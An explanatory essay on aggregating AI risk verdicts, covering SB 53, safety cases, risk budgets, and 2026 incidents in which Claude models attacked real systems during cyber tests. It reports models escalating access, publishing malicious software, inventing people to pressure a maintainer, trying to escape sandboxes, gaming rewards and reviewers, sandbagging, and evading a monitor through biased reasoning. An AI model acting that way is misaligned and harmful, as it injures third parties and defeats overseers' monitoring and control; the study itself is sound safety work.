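California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, puts several threats under one label. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing "any of the following": giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The same label therefore applies to a model that helps a terrorist and to one that escapes its developer. This is convenient for a law that imposes the same duties in each case. Those duties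 expressly cover the developer's internal use of its models. But the label "catastrophic risk" doesn't identify which safeguards a model needs.

A finding of no catastrophic risk is more informative because it rules out all three routes, but it still leaves gaps. A cyberattack that a criminal supervises throughout does not fit the second route, although it would count as cyber offence under the European code. The definition also considers each incident separately, so it does not count the combined damage from smaller ones. A hundred separate attacks that each did $20 million of damage would do $2 billion in total, but none would meet the definition.

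## Safety cases: building one conclusion from several arguments

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, but only "for a given application in a given environment", according to the UK Ministry of Defence definition quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Google requires one before it accepts a model at a critical capability level, and signatories of the European code have to give the AI Office something similar. Because the argument ends in one claim, a safety case could in principle cover several threats with one verdict. Researchers now have workable methods for arguing that a model is safe against a single threat, but combining those arguments is harder, partly because they use different measures and partly because they often rely on the same premises.

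### From the top claim to the evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) begins with a claim such as "deploying this system will not cause a catastrophe" and a limit on the probability of one, such as 0.1% over the period of deployment. The developer describes what it wants to deploy, including the software and people around the model, and who will have access. It then replaces "catastrophe" with specific outcomes that must not happen, such as terrorists making a weapon with the model's help or the model copying itself off the company's servers. For each outcome, the developer breaks the claim that it won't happen into smaller claims, until a test, an audit or an expert judgment can support each one directly.

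In the weapons branch, the developer might claim that the model can't help make a weapon because it fails a set of proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the steps involved. The developer must also argue that the testers got the model's best performance and that they thought of the routes a terrorist would. The claim about routes is usually hard to defend because testers always miss some.

The top claim in a tree like this holds only if every branch holds, so the developer is again requiring a pass on every threat.

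Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (containment, which for AI is done by the developer), or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference, which for AI means relying on the judgment of a credible AI adviser).

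Inability is the only one of these arguments that easily covers several threats. A model that can't design a pathogen can't do it for a terrorist or on its own initiative. Evidence that a model has no harmful aims does little to show whether a stranger can trick it into helping, nor does evidence that filters stop strangers do much to show how the model acts unasked. But inability arguments fail as models improve, so developers are losing the kind of evidence best suited to supporting a single verdict. Clymer and colleagues expected that a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. OpenAI already can't make an inability argument about Astra's hacking.

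Later work has mostly developed individual parts of a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides an inability argument for cyberattacks. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), by Balesni and colleagues, addresses scheming, in which a model pursues its real aims while hiding them from its developers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies claims, arguments and evidence and offers reusable templates, including one for judging how much risk a new model adds when nobody knows the true level of risk.

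### A misuse case: how long do the safeguards hold an attacker up?

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete argument for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't use an inability argument. It instead claims that the model with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which it might measure in deaths a year.

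The evidence comes from a red team, people the developer pays to attack its system. They work through a list of harmful requests that experts consider representative, and the developer records how long each person takes to get useful answers. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds the time a banned attacker would spend getting a new account.

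The developer then converts time into harm. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards reduce harm by delaying the attacker. If ten weeks with the unprotected model would give a 2% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 15 weeks, the attacker reaches 2% only after 25 weeks. Many will have given up by then.

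Suppose there are ten attempts a year and a success kills 1,000 people on average. Without the model, the average chance of success is 0.1%, so the expected deaths are 10 a year. The unprotected model raises the chance to 1% and the expected deaths to 100, while the protected model raises them to 0.15% and 15. The developer compares the protected model's increase of five deaths a year with its limit.

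Attackers may find better methods after release, so the argument also depends on how quickly the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer keeps testing and corrects any problem within a month. In one simulation, someone discovers a trick that defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers need time to use what they learn. Responding within a month is fast enough in that case, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

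Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Still, a critic can dispute a specific parameter, such as the number of attempts or the skill of the red team, and work out how much the answer would change.

### A sabotage case: would the model do it, and could it hide it?

Anthropic's (2025) *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded everyday misalignment, such as sycophancy, and harm that people cause deliberately.

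Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

Researchers tested concealment by giving the model an innocent main task and a harmful side task to complete in secret. When the model could reason in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The researchers also audited the model for dangerous goals, using more than a dozen methods. In contrived scenarios it tried blackmail on rare occasions, and it nearly always described openly what it was doing.

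These claims are not independent. Anthropic trusted the audit partly because a model so bad at concealment could hardly have fooled so many different tests. It believed the model was bad at concealment partly because the model was unreliable at anything complex. A more capable model would therefore weaken all three claims.

Anthropic applied the claims to nine pathways to catastrophe, which were an earlier version of the list in its 2026 Risk Reports. It rated each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be. Secretly doing poor safety research is easy, but a model would have to do it constantly, which is unlikely if it has no persistent bad goals. Planting a useful flaw in the company's code takes only a few actions, but they are hard to carry out and conceal. Leaking company secrets takes one easy action, so the general claims provide less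 assurance against it. Anthropic considered leaks the least well defended of the nine pathways, but also the furthest from catastrophe.

The company gave no probability for its overall rating of "very low" because it thought the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. It listed findings that would undermine the argument, such as an improvement in a new model's reasoning equivalent to three months' progress at the early-2025 pace.

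In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals. METR thought a model might hide a bad aim by never writing about it, especially if training had penalized such writing. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognize a test without any visible reasoning, which would make the audit less informative.

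Although some of the evidence about Opus 4's goals was in doubt, METR still accepted the conclusion because earlier models had given little cause for alarm and Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. Relying on those limits was reasonable for Opus 4, but the same doubts would matter much more for a stronger model.

Reviewers who read only a safety case start from the developer's own argument and may not notice which threats it omits. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that outside experts should also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. An inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had made a similar proposal.

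### Can the two conclusions be added?

| | Misuse case | Sabotage case |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the harm | A novice with less than $30,000 | The model |
| Main evidence | Time the red team needs to get past the safeguards | The model's goals and its inability to hide them |
| What a later change could break | An attacker finds a quick way around the safeguards | A new model is better at complex tasks or concealment |
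| Conclusion | Added harm is below a numerical limit | Risk is "very low" |

A developer with both arguments could say that its model passes on both threats. To state the total risk, it would have to put a number on "very low". In the earlier sabotage example, a 1% chance of sabotage added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If that is a yearly figure and the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the sabotage risk is 1,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.01% chance of sabotage would bring that down to ten. People could reasonably call either chance "very low". But if misuse adds five expected deaths, as in the misuse example, sabotage makes up almost all of the total risk at the higher chance and two-thirds of it at the lower.

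Reporting only the number from the misuse case, because it is the one available, would not be honest either. It would give the better-measured threat all the weight in the total.

### Adding risks and adding doubts

If a developer had numbers for three threats, it would need to distinguish the probability of each harm from its own confidence in the argument for that probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time. That figure measures how far to trust the forecaster rather than describing the weather. Similarly, a developer might claim that the risk from a threat is at most 1% and be 95% confident in its argument for that claim.

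If each of three threats has a probability of at most 1%, the chance that at least one happens is at most 3%, however the threats are related. If each has a probability of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one happens is 2.97% if they are independent and 1% if they always happen together.

Doubts about claims add up in the same way. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the three claims, the doubts add up to at most 15%, so it can be at least 85% confident that all three are true. If the doubts are independent, its confidence in all three should be 85.7%.

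The developer can therefore be at least 85% confident that the total risk is at most 3%. It would overstate its evidence if it reported the 3% without a confidence level or claimed 95% confidence in it.

Real arguments have many more than three claims. Barrett and colleagues examined one small part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part has seven components, counting the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion. To be 95% confident in the whole, the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each one. The answer is nearly the same whether the analyst adds the doubts or multiplies the confidences. (Barrett and colleagues say that adding is exact for independent doubts. It is actually exact when no two doubts can be true together, and a cautious bound otherwise.)

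The two methods diverge when confidence is lower. Barrett and colleagues tried confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence on the three main steps, with some further doubt about the assumptions. Multiplying the confidence levels left about 20% confidence in the whole case, while adding up the doubts left none.

These methods also penalize thoroughness. Each added claim that is less than certain lowers the final confidence figure, so a developer that writes down its awkward assumptions looks less sure than one that leaves them out. Comparing two companies' figures would be misleading unless their arguments were equally complete.

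### One cause, several failures

Now suppose that all three claims rest on the same tests, and that the only source of doubt is a 5% chance that the model recognizes those tests and behaves better during them than it otherwise would. Confidence in each claim is still 95%, but if the model is doing this, all three arguments fail together.

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues gave the rule for such cases: P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. Let A and B be the failures of two of the arguments, each with a probability of 5%. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the shared cause means that B guarantees A, the chance is 1 × 0.05, or 5%. The shared cause raises the chance that all three arguments fail from one in 8,000 to one in 20.

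Because the doubts coincide, the developer's confidence that nothing has failed is 95% instead of about 85%. The average number of failures is still 0.15. But a failure would be more serious, and none of the three lines in the developer's report would show this. A developer that loses one argument still has the others and may have time for repairs, whereas here it would lose all three at once, along with the tests that should have warned it.

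The remedy is to list the shared cause separately. Suppose there is a 5% chance that test gaming has made the tests unsound, and that the developer would be 99% confident in each of the three claims if the tests were sound. Its confidence in all three is then at least 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. Removing every other doubt about one claim would raise this only to 93%, while ruling out test gaming would raise it to 97%. A developer that saw only three separate figures of about 94% would not know which doubt to work on first.

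The two published cases share a premise of this kind, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues include it as a claim in the misuse case, and Anthropic's audit relies on it too. The premise matters less for misuse. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model with secret aims would probably have no reason to help a novice cause mass harm, so the red team's results might hold even if the model were gaming other tests.

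They also argued that models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. That fairly described models in early 2025, but it is less reassuring about Astra, because OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes. An inability argument about weapons is more vulnerable than a safeguards argument, because it fails if the model is sandbagging.

Shared causes also matter within a single threat, because companies run many copies of a model. If each of *n* copies had an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million copies with a one-in-a-billion chance each, that is about 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues rejected this formula in 2024, partly because a developer that caught one attempt would tighten its safeguards against the next. They also warned that many copies might misbehave at once, before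 anyone could respond. Because the copies have the same training, whatever causes one to misbehave may also affect the others.

### Risk budgets

Aviation engineers avoid some of these problems by setting a limit on the total risk first. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a safety objective of less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allow each condition one accident per billion flight hours (100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the same limit for each condition from US guidance of 1988.

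Unlike the European code's separate limits, a budget like this does guarantee the total, provided that the engineers have not undercounted the failure conditions.

A budget can also be badly wrong if engineers miss a shared cause. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if three computers fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion hours. But if the computers share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the aircraft is about 1,000 times less safe than calculated. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, has a section on common causes, and the underlying regulation includes a no-single-failure requirement as well as probabilities. A model that games its tests would be this kind of single failure.

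Regulators can also limit only the total risk. US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from falling debris, toxic releases and blast separately, each to 30 in a million. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with one limit for the three combined, which Koessler and colleagues give as 100 in a million. The old limits added up to 90, so the permitted total barely changed. But a launch with risks of 80, 5 and 5 in a million would have failed before and could now pass. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, still uses the combined approach. The risks can be combined because all three are measured in the same unit, the expected number of casualties.

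AI developers could use expected deaths or economic damage in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues see this as an advantage of risk thresholds, because a company could apply the same standard to cyberattacks and weapons instead of accidentally allowing far more risk from one than from the other.

These estimates are hard to get. There are few past AI incidents to learn from, researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Waiting for more data would take too long, because a company would need about 30,000 comparable years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below one in 10,000. Aviation engineers can't observe one-in-a-billion failure rates directly, so they calculate them from the failure rates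 of parts. This method doesn't work for a language model, which has no parts with known failure rates.

Even the period that a risk budget should cover is unsettled for AI, whereas airlines use flight hours and nuclear regulators use reactor-years. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but note that this would exclude a weapons project that took several years.

They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. If decisions depended mainly on risk estimates, companies would also be tempted to produce low ones. To make this harder, they suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the final figure.

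Emergency aircraft evacuations vary so much that the FAA has not been able to define suitable scenarios for calculating the probability of some equipment failures, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could require that, for each threat, at least one safeguard would still work if the model had gamed every test. Identity checks and separate filters might meet that requirement for misuse. Anthropic would have struggled to meet it for sabotage in 2025, when it rated its monitoring and related safeguards as weak or moderate protection on eight of the nine pathways.

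## The Claude Mythos models: better average behavior, higher assessed risk

In April 2026, Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as both its best-aligned release so far and riskier than earlier models. Both can be true, because alignment tests mostly measure how often a model misbehaves, while risk also depends on how much work people give it and how much damage a failure can do. That summer, Anthropic and the UK government disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The assessors still disagree about what those attacks mean for the models' alignment.

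### The April assessment

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers only sabotage among the threats in the company's Risk Reports, and leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. Anthropic estimated separately how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt sabotage and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It concluded that Mythos Preview seemed to be the "best-aligned model" it had released. It rated the overall risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models."

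The evidence on alignment came from audits, monitoring during training, and Anthropic's own early use of Mythos Preview. In training, the model sometimes escalated its access when something blocked it, but Anthropic found no clear case of deceptive or very surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task. Anthropic later tested its models on 12 scenarios designed to draw out biased reasoning, in which a model explains away a rule or an inconvenient fact, and scored them from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, compared with roughly 4.5 to 5.9 for earlier production models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Mythos Preview or three other Claude models, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*.

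Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and padding its answers with caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic gave the model a new 24-hour alignment review before using it widely as an agent. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behavior emerged only in later internal use. The label "best-aligned" therefore reflected only what Anthropic had observed by April.

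The higher risk rating rested mainly on what the model could do and how Anthropic used it. Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at software engineering and hacking, which also made it better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for research, training and security work, some of it with little human involvement, and it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.6, by more than new releases usually do. This weakened one of Anthropic's standard arguments, that a new model probably has no dangerous goals because similar models have shown none in months of heavy use.

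### How risk can rise while behavior improves

The expected harm from a model's misbehavior is roughly

number of tasks × rate of bad actions × harm per bad action.

In a hypothetical example, an older model does a million tasks a year on its own and behaves badly in two out of every 10,000. If each of those 200 bad actions does one unit of harm, the total is 200 units. The newer model behaves badly half as often, but people give it four times as many tasks, and each failure does three times the harm because the tasks matter more. Its 400 bad actions do 1,200 units of harm, six times the older model's total (½ × 4 × 3 = 6), even though it is the better choice for any given task.

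For the harm to stay at its old level, the rate of bad actions would have to fall to a twelfth of what it was. Alternatively, better monitoring could stop five-sixths of the harm. Anthropic improved its monitoring before April but still judged that the risk had gone up.

A sixfold increase in risk can also leave the verdict unchanged. If the old model had a one-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, the new one has a six-in-100,000 chance, and both could reasonably count as "very low". Readers learn about the change only from the second half of Anthropic's rating, "but higher than for previous models".

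Good behavior may contribute to the increase, since a company is likely to give longer tasks and less supervision to a model it trusts. The number of tasks and the amount of harm would be different at other organizations. Anthropic left external use out of this rating because only a few customers had access to Mythos Preview, so a bank using the model couldn't have used "very low" as an estimate of its own risk.

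### Four break-ins during tests

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. On September 9, it disclosed a fourth, from January. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to find hidden data on a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

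The models went wrong in different ways, as Anthropic describes:

- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, broke into unrelated organizations' systems while looking for it, and stopped when it recognized a real company.
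- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. This happened in four separate runs.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work, and it went on to enter a third party's system.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. The company then ran an automated scan of 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

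In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. METR agreed to carry out an independent investigation.

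### The UK test of Mythos 5

AISI's case differed in that the internet connection was intentional. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, partly to find out whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

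AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

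Claude's apparent rate of misbehavior differs greatly between the two sets of incidents. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts it searched. The three it found first involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could reach the internet. In the UK test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's searches covered many models and AISI also counted less serious actions. Still, much of the difference must come from the situation, since a model with no internet connection can't attack anyone on the internet. An average over all of Claude's work would have almost completely hidden this behavior.

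### What the replays found

To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with small changes. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence in isolation, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

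Stronger evidence that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. At one point in the transcript, adding such evidence increased how often it noted that the target might be real from 11% to 88% of replays, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

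AISI's replays were less encouraging. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

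The other models had different problems. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but assumed it had permission to act against it. It did so in about 69% of unaltered replays, 23% of those with a notice that access was not permitted, and none of those in which the operator directly prohibited it. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to quit without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. A tester who knew only that all these models were "misaligned" wouldn't know whether to clarify the permissions, add a way to quit, or keep the model away from the internet.

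Anthropic also built new simulated tests and ran them on eight models. In one, the model could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, it could finish an ordinary coding job only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment where it runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a coding job |
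|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but they still took severely harmful actions in nearly a third of the hacking exercises. Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably inflated because the AI system running each test tries to provoke bad behavior.

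Which model looks best depends on the test. Opus 4.6 was safer than Opus 4.8 in the hacking exercise but more likely to try to leave its sandbox. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models on all the replications, but Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. In a third test, a simplified version of an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, none of the production models attacked. Anthropic had also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat, and it attacked in 38% of runs.

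In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had rated the two models "roughly comparable" in its behavior tests before release. Anthropic acknowledges that it saw no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed evidence about whether the environment was real.

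### Did newer models improve, or recognize the test?

In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The cause of the improvement is disputed. Anthropic attributes it mainly to changes in training, but the models may instead have attacked less because they noticed the evaluation, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains.

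Anthropic has some evidence for its view. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. In Anthropic's own hacking exercise, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the scenario was simulated, and less likely to do severe harm even when they did. But every severely harmful action by the newer models came after the model had called its surroundings simulated, and in Anthropic's exercise that was correct.

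Test recognition can therefore make the measured attack rate too low or too high. Suppose a model recognizes a test in 90% of runs. If it attacks in 5% of those runs and 40% of the others, testers see attacks in 8.5% of runs, but the rate would be 40% in real use, where there is no test to recognize. If the model instead attacks more when it recognizes a test, because it thinks nothing in a test matters, the two rates might be reversed. Testers would then see attacks in 36.5% of runs, and the rate in real use would be 5%.

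Anthropic's results look more like the reversed case, which would be reassuring if models called a situation simulated only when it was. But Mythos 5 repeatedly called its situation simulated while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic is more hesitant to generalize from such cases, but also considers the newer models' results a potential cause for concern.

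"This is a test" and "these people aren't real" are different beliefs, which is part of the difficulty. In the UK case and Anthropic's four cases, the models were being tested, but the people they affected were real. A well-behaved model could notice the test and still leave strangers alone. Evaluators would learn more by recording the two beliefs separately.

### The same events under three threat models

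The incidents show very little about how well Anthropic's products resist misuse, because no malicious user was involved and the testers had turned off the relevant safeguards. Anthropic later ran those safeguards on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The cyber filters on Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked all three. They flagged the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, almost immediately, as well as more than 40% of the models' later turns.

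That is reassuring about criminal use of Fable 5, but it doesn't apply to every use of the underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without those filters, by invitation, for defensive security work. If "aligned" were a property of the model alone, both products would have to get the same verdict.

The models clearly showed unprompted misalignment. The testers had asked them to hack within an exercise, but nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". This definition fits the UK case, though how clearly anyone had set the limits is open to dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its own design choices enabled the behavior "to some degree".

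Concealment matters most for catastrophic sabotage, because a model that undermined its developer's research over months would have to avoid being caught. Anthropic found no attempt in the four cases to hide evidence, coordinate with other AI systems, or pursue any goal beyond the assigned task. This is the best argument for keeping the catastrophic risk rating low after such serious failures, though Anthropic cited these incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment in August.

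The evidence on concealment, however, is only partly reassuring. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit that it might be causing harm when Anthropic told it that the operators would not read its answer (27% versus 13%). A monitor intended mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but its biased reasoning kept the monitor from flagging its actions almost as effectively as a deliberate lie would have.

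The UK case is harder to classify. Anthropic called the use of invented people "a severe form of dishonesty". The model was deceiving a stranger to complete its exercise, which is different from deceiving its developer to pursue some aim of its own. But one of the pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic listed in April was a model planting flaws in code to help later models, which might require getting bad code past a human reviewer. Mythos 5 tried to get bad code past a reviewer in the UK test, but failed.

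### What a single verdict would have told people

Before the disclosures, the main text of Mythos 5's system card rated the model's alignment risk "very low". The card's summary gave the risk as "low" until Anthropic corrected it on June 25 to match the main text.

For ordinary users of Fable 5, "very low" was a reasonable guide to the danger from hacking, since the filters would probably have stopped attacks like these. Anthropic also considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But its sandbox test shows that the underlying recklessness isn't limited to hacking. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of coding jobs that it couldn't otherwise finish. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight on a company's servers should know that figure, and how often their own jobs turn out to be impossible. Changing the verdict to "misaligned"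 would have given people who only use Claude to edit letters a scare with little reason behind it.

The testers most needed a more specific warning, because they ran the models without safeguards and gave them tasks that reward persistence. A statement such as "may attack outside systems if the exercise has no permitted solution" could have helped them. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to seal off the environment, confirm that each task is solvable, phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("you have no internet access"), and monitor runs as they happen. One of the replays suggests why instructions alone are not enough. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

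The verdict would have misled a regulator, because it covered only contributions to a later catastrophe. The rating could stay at "very low" even if a model broke into a handful of companies, though such break-ins could be crimes if a person committed them. A regulator would also want to know how thoroughly the developer had searched for incidents, since Anthropic's first search missed one. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI described its case as a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape" because it showed that agents can cause harm without anyone deliberately misusing them.

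A verdict of "improved" would not help much either. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which left regulators without an independent government check. The Institute for Security and Technology argues from the case of Mythos Preview that pre-release tests are still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It says developers should release models in stages, watch how they behave in use, and renew their authorization regularly. On this view, a verdict would need to state the date and the conditions under which it holds, since the same model can become riskier when people use it for something new.

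## Experiments: do different kinds of misbehavior rise and fall together?

One verdict would lose little information if a common cause moved all the measures together. A model that resisted misuse could then also be trusted to behave well unprompted. Some evidence supports a common cause. Across two dozen models, good behavior on one test usually went with good behavior on the others, and training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general. But in two quite different studies, a single score left about 40% of the variation in behavior unexplained, and further training can stop the measures from moving together.

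### How much one score can carry

A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose testers measure many models on four threats, and every pair of measures has the same correlation r. If they rescale each measure so that its variance, or spread across the models, is 1, the total variance is 4.

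The best single score is the sum of the four measures, divided by 2 to keep it on a comparable scale. The variance of the sum is 4 + 12r, because it includes four variances of 1 and twelve correlations of r. Dividing the sum by 2 divides its variance by 4, leaving 1 + 3r. The score therefore carries

(1 + 3r) / 4

of the total variance, which is 47.5% if r is 0.3 and 92.5% if r is 0.9.

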